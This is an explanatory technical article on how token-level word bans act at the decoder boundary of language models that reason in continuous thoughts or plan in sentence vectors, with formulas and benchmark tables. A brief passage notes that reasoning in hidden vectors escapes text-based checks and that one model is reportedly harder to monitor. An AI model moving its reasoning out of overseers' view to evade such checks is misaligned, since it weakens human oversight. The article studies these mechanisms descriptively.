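# Word bans in language models that reason or plan in continuous vectors

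## What is a word ban, and at what point does it act?

A word ban is a rule that stops a language model from outputting certain words while it generates text. Developers use bans to keep recipes from calling for equipment the cook does not own. The text game AI Dungeon let players keep unwanted words out of their stories, and translation researchers use bans to get a different second version of a sentence. In each case, the ban limits which words the model can choose without changing the computation that leads up to the choice.

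For most language models this makes little difference, because they do much of their computation through the words they write. Current frontier models write their reasoning in English on a "scratchpad" before they answer (Chivers, 2026, *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts*), so a ban that covers the scratchpad also covers the reasoning. But researchers have also built models that do part of their work in continuous vectors, which are lists of numbers rather than words, and produce text only afterwards. A word ban on such a model acts only after that work is done. Whether it can change what the model says, or only how the model says it, depends on how much the vectors have already determined by the time words appear, and on what the model produces in place of a banned word.

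### Logits and the mask

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide gives an average of about four characters per token in English and shows "ChatGPT is great!" split into six tokens: "Chat", "G", "PT", " is", " great" and "!". The space before "is" belongs to the token.

To choose the next token, a model first converts each token so far into an embedding, a vector that stands for it, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vectors that come out of the layers are hidden states. The last layer's hidden state at the latest position, h, holds what the model will use to pick the next token. A matrix W turns h into one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, z = Wh. These scores are the logits. The softmax function then converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

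p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(V))]

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. In the sampling procedure that Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) set out in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of generation methods, the program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

A word ban changes the logits before the softmax. It adds zero to the logit of each permitted token and a large negative number to the logit of each banned one. The source code of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, uses minus infinity, which makes a banned token's probability exactly zero. OpenAI's help page on logit bias describes a softer version, in which the developer can give any token a bias between −100 and 100, and −100 blocks the token "in most cases".

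In this invented example, a model must complete "The committee's answer was" and has only four tokens to choose from. A ban on " no" has the following effect.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Logit with ban | Probability with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " no" | 3 | 64.4% | −∞ | 0% |
| " yes" | 2 | 23.7% | 2 | 66.5% |
| " negative" | 1 | 8.7% | 1 | 24.5% |
| " unclear" | 0 | 3.2% | 0 | 9.0% |

The exponentials of the four logits are about 20.1, 7.4, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 31.2. The ban removes the 20.1 and leaves 11.1, so the probability of every remaining token rises by the same factor, 31.2/11.1 or about 2.8. A bias of −100 would give nearly the same result, leaving " no" with a probability of roughly 7 in 10^44. A bias of −2 would only lower the probability of " no" to about 20%.

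The ban doesn't change the ratios between the probabilities of the remaining tokens. " yes" was 2.7 times as likely as " negative" before the ban and still is after it, so the most probable output is now the opposite of what the model would have written, even though a synonym was available. Because the formula doesn't account for meaning, a synonym becomes the most probable output only if the model had already scored it above the other remaining tokens.

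This procedure does not change h, because the model computes h before the mask applies. The mask can change the text, however, and an ordinary language model takes its own text as input at the next step, so the next hidden state reflects the substitute word. A feedback path is any route by which emitted text becomes input to later vectors, and an ordinary model has one after every token.

### Why a word is not a token

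People choose words to ban, but the mask works on token numbers, and one word can have several. In OpenAI's example, "time" is token 2435 and " time", with a leading space, is token 640. The model stopped completing "Once upon a" with "time" only when both tokens had a bias of −100. The same OpenAI page bans "pot" with a single number, 1787, which presumably leaves at least one other spelling of the word available.

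Libraries try to account for the space before a word, with mixed success. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, the manual for a popular library, tells users to set the tokenizer so that it adds the space. The vLLM code encodes each banned word both with and without a space, but it keeps the spaced version only if it has the same number of tokens as the unspaced one. A word that is one token with a space and two without would still be allowed in the middle of a sentence, where most words occur.

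A ban also has to cover a word's capitalized and inflected forms. Hu, Rudinger and colleagues (2019), in *PARABANK*, built a large collection of English paraphrases by translating Czech sentences while banning words that appear in the existing English translation. Their ban on "for" also lists "For", and to suppress "mean" properly they list "means", "meaning" and "meant" as well. Linguists call a word as spelled in the text a surface form, and its dictionary form a lemma. Banning only the lemma still allows the other surface forms. The problem is worse in a language like Czech, where one word can take many forms. Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023), in *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, found that English-to-Czech systems often produced another form of the banned word.

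Many words also take more than one token. Jon and colleagues give the example of "decoding", which their tokenizer splits into "_deco" and "ding" (the underscore marks the start of a word). The simplest approach is to ban both tokens, but that also blocks any other word that contains either of them, such as "decorate" if its first token is "_deco". The better approach is to block only the token that would complete the banned sequence. For a sequence of n tokens, the vLLM code checks whether the last n − 1 tokens of the text match the first n − 1 tokens of the sequence. If they do, it adds minus infinity to the logit of the sequence's final token. The ban on "decoding" therefore has no effect until "_deco" appears, and then it blocks "ding" for one step. To track many bans at once, Jon and colleagues store them in a trie, a branching structure in which sequences that begin with the same tokens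 share a branch and each node lists the tokens that would complete a banned sequence.

This method blocks the word only at its end, when "deco" is already in the text. A program that picks one token at a time and never goes back has to continue from there, and may produce "decorating" or a non-word. Beam search, which keeps several candidate sentences in play, can instead drop the candidate that completed the word and continue with one that never started it. The check also compares token numbers rather than letters, so it would miss the word if the model spelled it as "_dec" plus "oding".

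### The decoder boundary

An encoder is a network that turns text into vectors, and a decoder turns vectors into text. The decoder boundary is where a model's continuous vectors become tokens. Every ban of the kind described above acts there. An ordinary language model crosses this boundary once per token, so it does very little computation between chances to intervene. Two families of research models do much more computation before they cross it.

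One family of models reasons in continuous thoughts. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) presents Coconut, a model that feeds its last hidden state directly back in as the next input, whereas an ordinary model would first turn that state into a token. Coconut does this for several steps and then returns to writing text. It outputs no tokens during these steps, so a ban has nothing to block.

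The other family of models plans in sentence vectors. *Large Concept Models* (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that reads a text as a series of vectors, one per sentence, and predicts the vector of the next sentence. A separate encoder and decoder from *SONAR* (2023) convert sentences in about 200 languages to vectors of 1,024 numbers and back. Their parameters stay frozen while the model trains. *SONAR-LLM* (2025) describes a compact version of this design, in which a model predicts the 1,024 numbers and the frozen SONAR decoder turns them into a sentence. The decoder works token by token with its own logits, and a ban would act on those.

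Both families appear to be confined to research. Hao and colleagues ran their main analysis of Coconut on GPT-2, a 2019 model that is small by current standards. Barrault and colleagues went up to 7 billion parameters and call their work a proof of concept. *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment*, a conference paper by Qiu, Duquenne and Schwenk (2026), extended Barrault and colleagues' Large Concept Model to images and video.

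The released product that comes closest to reasoning in continuous vectors is OpenAI's Astra. According to a press report that Hashim (2026) discusses in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Astra uses "recurrent depth", running some of its layers several times before it produces a token. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* illustrates this with a four-layer model that loops its middle layers until the data have gone through eight layers' worth of processing. This moves some reasoning out of the text, and Mint's *Caution* reports that OpenAI acknowledged it was less able to monitor Astra than the previous model. Still, each pass through the model ends in a token, and Astra still writes out a chain of thought. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A word ban therefore acts on Astra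 as it does on an ordinary language model, only with a longer wait between tokens. Astral Codex Ten says developers cannot yet train models to loop their thoughts without limit and drop the written reasoning altogether.

### Paraphrase and content change

A paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the same assertion, question or order. A content change results in a different assertion, question or order from the one the model would have produced without the ban. A ban can also damage a sentence, as when "deco" is completed as a non-word, which may make the sentence's meaning unclear.

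Banning a word can change only the wording, or it can change the message too. With "okay" banned, the system of Hu and colleagues turned "It didn't mean anything, okay?" into "It didn't mean anything, all right?", which means the same thing. In an example from Hugging Face's manual, GPT-2 completed "In a word, the cake is a" with "bit of a mess", but with "mess" banned it wrote "bit of a surprise". That changed the message, because a surprising cake may be very good.

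Other cases are harder to judge. Hu and colleagues banned "for" and "to" from "I told her I was proud to work for them" and got "I told her I was really proud of working with them". They present this as a paraphrase, and in casual conversation it probably is. But people work for an employer and with a colleague, so the two sentences would not be interchangeable in an employment dispute.

Proper names are also difficult, because they often have no synonym. *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, a post from the developers of AI Dungeon, describes asking GPT-3 for the capital of France while penalising the tokens " Paris" and " par". The model answered "France is a country". That clearly changes the content, but it is less clear what would have counted as a paraphrase. "The city where the Eiffel Tower stands" and "the French capital" both identify Paris, but only the first answers the question.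 So the same substitution can preserve the content in one context and lose it in another. Numbers are a little easier, since "12" can become "twelve" or "a dozen" with no loss, while "about ten" makes a different claim.

Loaded words are a hard case for the definition above. If a ban on "regime" leads the model to write "government", the sentence still refers to the same officials and reports the same acts, but it loses the speaker's disapproval. The definition counts this as a paraphrase if the disapproval was only implied, yet someone who bans the word to remove the slant would see that loss as the purpose of the ban. Jon and colleagues require a paraphrase to differ "without significant changes in meaning", so whether "government" meets their requirement depends on whether losing the disapproval is a significant change.

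Whether a ban succeeds also depends on its purpose. In OpenAI's recipe example, the cook has no pot, so the developer bans the word "pot", and OpenAI says the recipe might then include "saucepan". If that is just another name for the same vessel, the ban has removed the word, but the recipe still requires equipment the cook doesn't have.

### The claim in two premises

The claim that a late ban changes only the wording rests on two premises.

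1. **Meaning is settled.** By the time decoding begins, the vectors have fixed what the text will assert, ask or order.
2. **Wording is open.** The same vectors leave the decoder more than one way to express it.

The conclusion is that a ban at the decoder boundary can only force a paraphrase.

Barrault and colleagues say they aim to model reasoning "at a purely semantic level", and they point out that the model's output vectors can be decoded into another language without repeating the reasoning. If one sentence vector can yield both an English and a French sentence, it can probably also yield two different English sentences.

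However, the conclusion does not follow from the premises alone. Suppose that the vector for the committee's answer settles the meaning as a refusal, and that both " no" and " negative" would express it. Both premises hold, yet if the decoder scores " yes" second, banning " no" produces an acceptance. The argument must also assume that the highest-scoring alternatives to the banned word keep its meaning. Whether they do has to be tested for each decoder, which may keep the meaning for common verbs but not for names. The argument also covers only text that comes directly out of vectors the model has already computed. Where there is a feedback path, the substitute word helps determine the next vectors, whose meaning was not settled when the ban took effect.

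## What can a ban reach when a model reasons in continuous thoughts?

Unlike an ordinary language model, Coconut does not feed written words back into itself while it reasons in continuous thoughts, so a ban leaves those thoughts unchanged and can alter only the short answer that follows. But the newer models that come close to the accuracy of written reasoning also write a lot of text before, between or after their thoughts, and a ban can change the reasoning in that text.

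### How Coconut reasons

Hao and colleagues designed Coconut for problems that language models usually solve by writing out the reasoning steps before the answer, called a chain of thought. Coconut switches between a language mode, in which it writes tokens like any other language model, and a latent mode, in which it feeds its hidden states back in as continuous thoughts.

Two special tokens mark the start and end of latent mode. The program adds the opening marker right after the question, and the model's hidden state at that marker is the first thought. The program appends this thought to the input, as though it were the embedding of another token, and runs the model again to get the second thought. After the last thought, the program appends the closing marker, and the model returns to language mode to write its answer. Hao and colleagues considered either using a small classifier to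 determine from the thoughts when to stop, or always stopping after the same number of thoughts. Both worked about equally well, so they mostly used a fixed number.

Hao and colleagues write that the model's next-token probabilities are "not defined" in latent mode, because a thought is "not intended to be mapped back to language space". A researcher can still apply the matrix W and the softmax to a thought to see which tokens it resembles, but the model does not use the result.

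No dataset contains correct thoughts to learn from, so Hao and colleagues start from written reasoning and remove it in stages. One of their problems asks what John pays per year to have his grass cut. The grass grows half an inch a month, each cut takes it from 4 inches down to 2, and a cut costs $100. The written solution has four steps:

4 − 2 = 2; 2 / 0.5 = 4; 12 / 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300

The model first trains on complete solutions like this one. In the next stage, two thoughts replace the first step, and the model learns to write the other three steps and the answer. Then four thoughts replace the first two steps, and six replace the first three. The last stage removes the remaining written reasoning, leaving six thoughts and the answer.

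The training signal comes only from the remaining text, so the thoughts don't need to encode the sentences they replaced, as long as they help the model predict what comes next. The gradual schedule was essential. When Hao and colleagues skipped it and trained directly on the last stage, the model solved 14.4% of arithmetic problems, slightly fewer than a model that answered without reasoning.

### Why the thoughts stay the same

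Let x be the question with the opening marker at its end, E(x) the embeddings of its tokens, and F the pass through the model that produces the last hidden state. The thoughts are:

t(1) = F(E(x))

t(k+1) = F(E(x), t(1), …, t(k))

After K thoughts and the closing marker c, the model computes the logits for the answer's m-th token from the thoughts and the answer tokens y written so far:

z(m) = W · F(E(x), t(1), …, t(K), e(c), y(1), …, y(m−1)) + mask

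The mask appears only in the last formula, so a ban does not change the thoughts. The first thought depends only on the question and the model's parameters, which are the same with and without the ban. Each later thought depends on these and the thoughts before it, so it is the same too. The answer cannot change the thoughts either, because each position in the model takes input only from earlier positions.

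The argument covers other models of this type. The formula in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) allows a function g to transform each hidden state before it goes back in as input, and the proof holds as long as g doesn't use the masked logits. Some models sample their thoughts at random, as in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026), where the probability distribution depends on the question. Two runs on the same question can then differ even without a ban. But the ban doesn't change the distribution, so a run with the ban and a run without it will have the same thoughts if they use the same random numbers.

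The logits for the first answer token are therefore also the same before the mask applies. Hao and colleagues always pick the highest-scoring token, so the answer stays the same until a banned token would have scored highest, and if that never happens, the ban has no effect.

The proof doesn't apply in two cases. The first is when the model writes text before or between thoughts, because a ban can change that text and, through it, the thoughts that follow. The same is true in a conversation if an earlier answer becomes part of the next question. The second is when the stopping rule depends on tokens or their probabilities. A ban could then change the number of thoughts, although any thoughts reached both with and without the ban would still be identical. Coconut's classifier uses only the thoughts to decide when to stop, so a ban doesn't affect it.

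### What the same ban does to written reasoning

*The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of latent reasoning in chess, explains that in a written chain of thought, the model has to turn each step into tokens and read them back before it can use them. This gives a ban many more chances to interfere than it has when the model reasons in continuous thoughts.

Suppose a developer bans the token "12" and a model that writes out its steps works on the problem about John's grass. The third step needs a 12, for the months in a year. Without it, the model might write "10/4=2.5" and then "100*2.5=250", and conclude that John pays $250. The ban changes the answer even though the correct answer, "300", doesn't contain the banned number. A more capable model might work around the ban, for instance by writing "twelve". Coconut doesn't need to, because it never writes the third step. Its thoughts may well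 represent the number of months, but the ban applies only to written tokens, so the answer is still "300".

According to Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, writing steps out has the advantage of removing small errors. When the model picks a token, small errors in its hidden state disappear as long as the right token still scores highest, so the next step starts without them. A continuous thought carries its errors forward, which Zou and colleagues use to explain why Coconut does worse than written reasoning on arithmetic. Banning the right token prevents this error correction, because the model has to pick a different token however accurate its hidden state is, and the next step then starts from a wrong symbol.

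Hao and colleagues also tested cases between fully written and fully latent reasoning. On logic problems of up to six steps, they placed the closing marker after zero to six thoughts, and the model wrote out the remaining steps. A ban could change the reasoning from the third step onwards if the model used two thoughts, but only the answer if it used six.

### What is left to ban

The answers in Coconut's tests are very short. The arithmetic answers are numbers such as "300". The answers to one set of logic problems are "True" or "False", and the answers to another are short sentences about made-up categories, such as "Tom is a lempus."

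These answers leave little room for paraphrase. A model that has only learned to answer "True" or "False" will most likely answer "True" if "False" is banned. If the question is whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus, a ban on "lempus" will probably make the model answer "scrompus". In both cases the ban reverses the answer without changing the thoughts that led to it.

Numbers offer more alternatives. Suppose the thoughts have led to the answer 42, which the tokenizer treats as a single token, and a developer bans that token. With invented probabilities, the first token of the answer might look like this:

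| First token | Probability | Probability with ban | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "42" | 90% | 0% | none |
| "40" | 4% | 40% | a wrong number |
| "48" | 3% | 30% | a wrong number |
| "4" | 2% | 20% | "42" written as two tokens, or another number |
| end of answer | 0.9% | 9% | a blank |
| "forty" | 0.1% | 1% | probably "forty-two" |

The most likely answer is now "40", which is a content change. "Forty-two" would be a paraphrase, but its probability starts very low because the model trained on about 386,000 arithmetic problems with answers in digits. Training of this kind teaches the model to avoid the wording it would need to express the same answer under a ban.

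If the model writes "4" and then "2", the reader sees "42" and the ban has failed. If the developer also bans that sequence, the model might stop at "4", write "41", or give a malformed answer such as "4/".

### How well Coconut performs

Hao and colleagues' main results are from 2024 and use GPT-2. GSM8k contains grade-school arithmetic problems, and ProntoQA contains true-or-false logic problems. Hao and colleagues created ProsQA, which requires the model to search a network of statements for a path to the right answer.

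| Method | GSM8k accuracy | GSM8k tokens | ProntoQA accuracy | ProntoQA tokens | ProsQA accuracy | ProsQA tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 25.0 | 98.8% | 92.5 | 77.5% | 49.4 |
| No chain of thought | 16.5% | 2.2 | 93.8% | 3.0 | 76.7% | 8.2 |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 8.2 | 99.8% | 9.0 | 97.0% | 14.2 |

On all three datasets, Coconut's token count is exactly six higher than that of the model without a chain of thought. Coconut uses six continuous thoughts, so the counts evidently include them. A ban can therefore act on about two visible tokens on GSM8k, three on ProntoQA and eight on ProsQA.

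Most of the improvement on ProsQA comes from the training schedule rather than the continuous thoughts. Hao and colleagues trained another version on the same schedule but without any thoughts, and it scored 99.9% on ProntoQA and 95.5% on ProsQA. The thoughts made a clear difference only on GSM8k, where the version without them scored 21.6%. The choice of version hardly matters for a word ban, though, because a model without thoughts must reason inside its layers, and the mask doesn't reach that reasoning either until the model starts to write.

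### Larger models

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a successor to Coconut, nearly closed the gap between continuous and written reasoning in arithmetic on GPT-2. It trains one model on two tasks at once. The model learns to write out its reasoning as the teacher and to use six continuous thoughts as the student. Training pushes the student's hidden states to match the teacher's at a single point, the colon in "The answer is:". With continuous thoughts, GPT-2 scored 43.7% on GSM8k, against 44.1% with written reasoning. On the larger Llama 3.2 1B, the scores were 55.6% and 61.6%.

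CODI passes each thought through a small network before feeding it back, but that network doesn't use logits, and the program, not the model, inserts the closing marker. So the proof also holds for CODI. On GPT-2, CODI moved the whole chain of reasoning out of a ban's reach and lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy.

Coconut has done less well on larger models. Hao and colleagues found that, compared with no chain of thought, it raised GSM8k accuracy from 26.0% to 31.7% on Llama 3.2 3B but only from 42.2% to 43.6% on Llama 3 8B. They suggest that larger models have had so much training on language that latent reasoning is harder for them to learn. In *Beyond Tokens*, a 2026 conference paper, Lv, Wang and colleagues tested Coconut on four sets of general-knowledge questions, where it averaged about one point below written reasoning on both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

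The most direct comparison comes from Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*. They trained Qwen3-8B with several methods, including their own, SWITCH, which mixes text and continuous thoughts. They tested each method on GSM8k and on the harder problems of MATH-500. The token counts below include only visible text.

| Method | GSM8k accuracy | GSM8k tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
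|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chain of thought | 28.4% | 12 | 11.3% | 14 |
| Coconut | 76.1% | 9.8 | 46.6% | 9.6 |
| CODI | 76.4% | 9.9 | 48.3% | 10.2 |
| Written chain of thought | 88.6% | 1,819 | 80.6% | 2,079 |
| SWITCH | 89.2% | 1,608 | 79.3% | 1,721 |

A ban can act on about ten tokens in Coconut and CODI, which score more than 30 points below written reasoning on the harder problems. SWITCH scores close to written reasoning, and a ban can act on more than 1,600 of its tokens. Its exact score on MATH-500 is uncertain because Yang and colleagues report 79.3% both as the overall accuracy and as the accuracy on only the problems where the model used latent mode. In an appendix, they report 72.6% for the default version.

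### Models that alternate between text and thoughts

SWITCH generates text until it produces an opening marker, then generates at least a few continuous thoughts, produces a closing marker and returns to text. It can do this several times in one solution. Yang and colleagues note that its latent steps are "deterministic given the preceding text", so the proof still applies to each block of thoughts as long as the text before it is the same. A ban can change that text, so the thoughts are identical up to the first token that the ban changes and can differ after it.

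The opening marker is a token with its own logit, so a developer could ban it. This would force the model to write out all of its reasoning and expose that reasoning to any other bans. A ban on other words can also affect latent reasoning, because if it changes a word before the marker, the model may enter latent mode at a different point or not at all.

How much this would reduce accuracy depends on how much of the reasoning happens in the continuous thoughts. Yang and colleagues looked at problems where SWITCH had used latent mode and answered correctly. When they skipped the latent steps, it still got 81.0% of these right. When they fed back zeros instead of the model's hidden states, accuracy fell to 33.3%, but with random vectors of the same length it was 90.5%. They conclude that the latent steps perform important computation, but the random-vector result suggests otherwise, since those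 vectors carry no reasoning and did little harm. The zeros may have hurt mainly because the model had never seen such an input. If so, SWITCH does most of its reasoning in the text, where a ban can change it.

The same doubt applies to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which set one thought at a time to zero in Coconut and CODI. This changed 10% to 20% of answers or more on GSM8k for several models, and mostly fewer than 10% on commonsense questions. So at least some answers depend on the thoughts, but zeroing probably overstates how many.

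LaTER, another hybrid, does all its latent reasoning before writing out a chain of thought. *LaTER* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Qwen3-14B without extra training. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 73.3%, equivalent to one more problem solved, while the average number of tokens fell from 15,730 to 10,661. A version with extra training reached 80.0%. Because the latent thoughts all come before the text, a ban normally leaves them all unchanged. It can still change the answer, because the model then writes thousands of tokens of reasoning and uses them as input for what follows.

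The version of LaTER without extra training is also an example of a stopping rule that a ban could affect. At each latent step, the program converts the hidden state into token probabilities and computes their entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. It ends latent mode when the entropy exceeds 7 or when the most likely token is one that normally ends a text or a chain of thought. If the program applied a ban before this calculation, removing a token with probability p would change the entropy from H to

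H′ = (H + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)) / (1 − p)

If the entropy is 6.9 and the banned word has a probability of 5%, masking the word raises the entropy to about 7.05, and the model would stop thinking sooner than it would without the ban. The program can avoid this by computing the entropy before it applies the mask.

In another family of hybrids, a ban can change the thoughts themselves. *SwiReasoning* (Shi, Asi and colleagues, 2025) switches an ordinary model between text and latent reasoning according to whether its entropy is rising or falling. In latent mode, the next input is a mixture of all the token embeddings, weighted by probability, rather than the hidden state that Coconut would use. The softmax produces these probabilities, so if the program applies the mask first, the banned token drops out of the mixture and the other tokens take up its share. In the earlier example of the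 committee's answer, the thought would go from 64.4% " no" to 66.5% " yes", and the model would continue reasoning from that mixture without having written any text.

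## What can a ban reach when a model predicts whole sentences as vectors?

A model that plans in sentence vectors fixes the vector for its next sentence before the decoder writes any of it. A ban can change the sentence the decoder writes from that vector, but not the vector itself. A ban is therefore weaker than requiring the whole system to produce a sentence without the word, because the system could then choose a different vector and write about something else.

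### From text to vectors and back

A program splits the text into sentences and encodes each one as a vector with SONAR. The Large Concept Model then predicts the vector of the next sentence and passes it to the frozen decoder. Barrault and colleagues assume an average sentence of 10 to 20 tokens, so the model makes one prediction where an ordinary language model would make 10 to 20.

Some of these sentences are actually fragments, because SONAR reproduces long sentences less accurately and Barrault and colleagues split any over 200 characters into shorter pieces. The decoder writes each piece separately, so a ban that checks only the current piece would miss a banned phrase that spans two pieces. This should be rare, because the splitting program looks for natural breaks.

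The SONAR decoder receives only the current sentence's vector, so it can't use earlier sentences to find a substitute for a banned word. Suppose a story has introduced Anna as the club's treasurer, the next vector stands for "Anna resigned", and a developer has banned "Anna". An ordinary language model could use the earlier text to write "The treasurer resigned." The SONAR decoder can't do that unless the vector includes Anna's job. It might write "She resigned" or use another name.

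The decision to stop also depends on vectors. Barrault and colleagues ended every training document with the sentence "End of text." During generation, the program compares each predicted vector with the vector for that sentence, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. It stops if the similarity exceeds 0.9. An ordinary language model stops when it outputs a special token, so a developer can keep it writing by banning that token. Banning "End" or "text" would not keep the Large Concept Model going, because the program checks only the vector.

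In one experiment, Barrault and colleagues had the model do even more of its work in vectors, where a word ban doesn't apply. They trained a version of it to predict a plan at each paragraph break, a single vector for the topic of the next paragraph. The model then wrote the paragraph with that vector as part of its input. Coherence rose slightly, from 2.74 without plans to 2.82 with them, on a scale from 0 to 5 scored by an automatic judge. The researchers left the plans out of the text they scored, and a reader wouldn't need to see them either. If a developer banned the word "bridge", this model could still plan a paragraph about a bridge, and the decoder would then have to describe the bridge without using that word.

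### Where randomness enters

Barrault and colleagues built several versions of the model, which differ in how they predict the next vector. The simplest version uses regression. A network much like an ordinary language model takes the vectors of the earlier sentences and outputs one new vector:

v̂(n) = f(v(1), …, v(n−1))

Training reduces the squared distance between this prediction and the vector of the sentence that actually came next. The same earlier vectors always lead to the same prediction. Gitpedia's *Large concept model* (2024), a copy of Meta's guide to the code, includes a command for testing this version with random sampling switched off. The drawback of regression is that a text can usually continue with several different meanings, and the predicted vector tends to land between them.

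The diffusion versions avoid this by drawing one continuation at random, with a method that researchers first used to generate images. During training, the program takes the true vector v of the next sentence and mixes it with random noise ε:

noisy vector = αv + σε, where α² + σ² = 1

The vector is nearly intact when α is close to 1, and only noise is left when α is 0. The model learns to recover v from the noisy vector and the earlier sentences, at 100 different noise levels. When it generates text, it has no true vector to recover, so it starts from pure noise and gradually removes the noise until it has a usable sentence vector.

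The two-tower version divides this work between two networks. The contextualizer processes the vectors of the earlier sentences. The denoiser starts with a random vector and removes noise from it over 40 steps, using the contextualizer's output at each step. In the version with 1.6 billion parameters, the contextualizer has 5 layers and the denoiser has 13.

Chance affects the result at two points, both before the decoder boundary. The program draws the starting vector at random, and it adds noise during the 40 steps so that the model doesn't always produce the most typical sentence. After the boundary, the result doesn't normally depend on chance, because the code released with *SONAR* uses beam search by default, with five candidates. The same vector therefore gives the same sentence every time, unless a developer switches to random sampling.

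A ban doesn't affect this noise. The same earlier vectors and random numbers give the same result with or without a ban, as they do when a model samples continuous thoughts at random.

The program also has a setting that controls how closely the new sentence follows from the earlier ones. At each step, the denoiser makes one prediction with the earlier sentences and another without them. By default, the program multiplies the prediction with context by three and subtracts twice the prediction without it, which exaggerates the context's effect. Barrault and colleagues found that raising the setting ties the new sentence more closely to the preceding text but also makes the model more likely to paraphrase that text. The setting therefore affects which meanings are likely, and a word ban at the decoder doesn't change it.

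Diffusion worked much better than regression. After further training on stories, the two-tower diffusion version scored 0.938 for coherence on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.482 for the regression version and 0.984 for a token-based model of similar size trained on the same data. The researchers therefore chose the two-tower version for the larger, 7-billion-parameter model. Qiu and colleagues also used it for their extension to images and video, so it is the version that matters most for word bans.

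### One set of vectors, several languages

The Large Concept Model can produce the same text in several languages without repeating its reasoning, because the user sets the language only when the decoder runs.

Barrault and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter model, trained only on English text, by having it summarise news articles in 42 languages. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, a measure from 0 to 100 of how many words a text shares, in the same order, with a reference. The model averaged 20.2 across the six languages officially supported by both it and Llama 3.1 8B, a token-based model of similar size that averaged 19.7. It scored 30.4 in Vietnamese, which it could not have learned during its own training, so SONAR must have supplied the language. This is good evidence that the vectors carry content between languages, but weaker evidence that they carry all of it, because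 a summary can share many words with the reference and still get a name or a number wrong.

The decoder handles the language, so developers have to write a separate word ban for each language. A ban on "rejected" does not block the French "a rejeté", although both may come from the same vector. But SONAR's single text decoder uses one set of tokens for all its languages, so a developer who bans the English word "pain" and forgets to lift the ban for French will probably also block the French word for bread.

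Decoding into a second language can also help check what a ban did. A researcher could decode one vector into English with the ban and into French without it, and compare the two. If the French sentence is about a rejection and the English one is about a discussion, the content changed in the decoder, not in the vector. The check isn't perfect, because the French translation can also contain errors.

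The vectors in Qiu and colleagues' model may come from video rather than text. In their illustration, a user shows the model a video and asks which animal is in it, and the model answers "2 pandas." A ban on "pandas" would act only after the model had processed the video and predicted the answer's vector.

### Training on words through a frozen decoder

Like the regression version, SONAR-LLM predicts each sentence vector directly, without diffusion. But it is trained to make the frozen decoder more likely to write the true sentence from the predicted vector, rather than to reduce the distance between the predicted vector and the true one.

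Suppose the next sentence in a training story is "Her name was Daisy." The program gives the predicted vector to the decoder and records the probability of the first token, "Her". It then supplies "Her" and records the probability of " name", and so on to the end of the sentence. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

L = −[log p(s(1) | v̂) + log p(s(2) | v̂, s(1)) + …]

where v̂ is the predicted vector and s(1), s(2) and so on are the tokens of the true sentence. The program works backwards through the decoder to find out how each of the 1,024 numbers should change to make those tokens more likely. It then adjusts the model that produced the vector and leaves the decoder as it was.

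Training now penalises the errors that show up in the text, which is an advantage over regression. A vector can have a low regression loss because it is numerically close to the right one, yet still decode into a wrong sentence.

The token-level loss may also matter for word bans, because it penalises synonyms directly. If the training text has "turned down" and the predicted vector makes the decoder favour "rejected", the loss goes up even though the meaning is the same. This could push the model towards vectors that strongly favour one wording and leave little probability for the alternatives the decoder would need under a ban. But the training data contain similar situations in different words, and when the model can't predict which wording comes next, the lowest loss comes from a vector that lets the decoder spread its probability over several wordings.

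*SONAR-LLM* compares four kinds of model on short children's stories. Each model continued 512 stories from their first two sentences, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, graded the continuations. The scores below are out of ten and come from the largest models, which the paper labels 900M. SONAR-LLM and the regression model have about 700 million trainable parameters at this size, because their encoder and decoder are not trained.

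| Model | Grammar | Creativity | Coherence | Plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token model | 9.1 | 6.2 | 8.1 | 7.0 |
| SONAR-LLM | 7.1 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Large Concept Model, diffusion | 3.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Large Concept Model, regression | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

SONAR-LLM is clearly the best of the three models that predict sentence vectors, but it scores about two points below the token model in grammar and coherence. The diffusion model does far worse here than in Barrault and colleagues' tests, where it nearly matched a token model. The two tests used different graders, and Barrault and colleagues trained a larger model on much more varied text. The diffusion model may therefore have scored low here because diffusion needs more data or a larger model, not because it fails in general.

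SONAR-LLM matched the token model on a narrower task, predicting the third sentence of a story from the first two. Both scored 39.4 on ROUGE-L, while the diffusion model scored 31.2. SONAR-LLM fell behind again in summarising CNN and Daily Mail articles, scoring 15.5 against the token model's 19.3.

Training the decoder along with the model, instead of keeping it frozen, made no clear difference to summaries. But in a test where the model had to find an exact number in a long text, it raised accuracy from 21.6% to 41%. With the frozen decoder, the model got nearly four out of five numbers wrong even without a ban.

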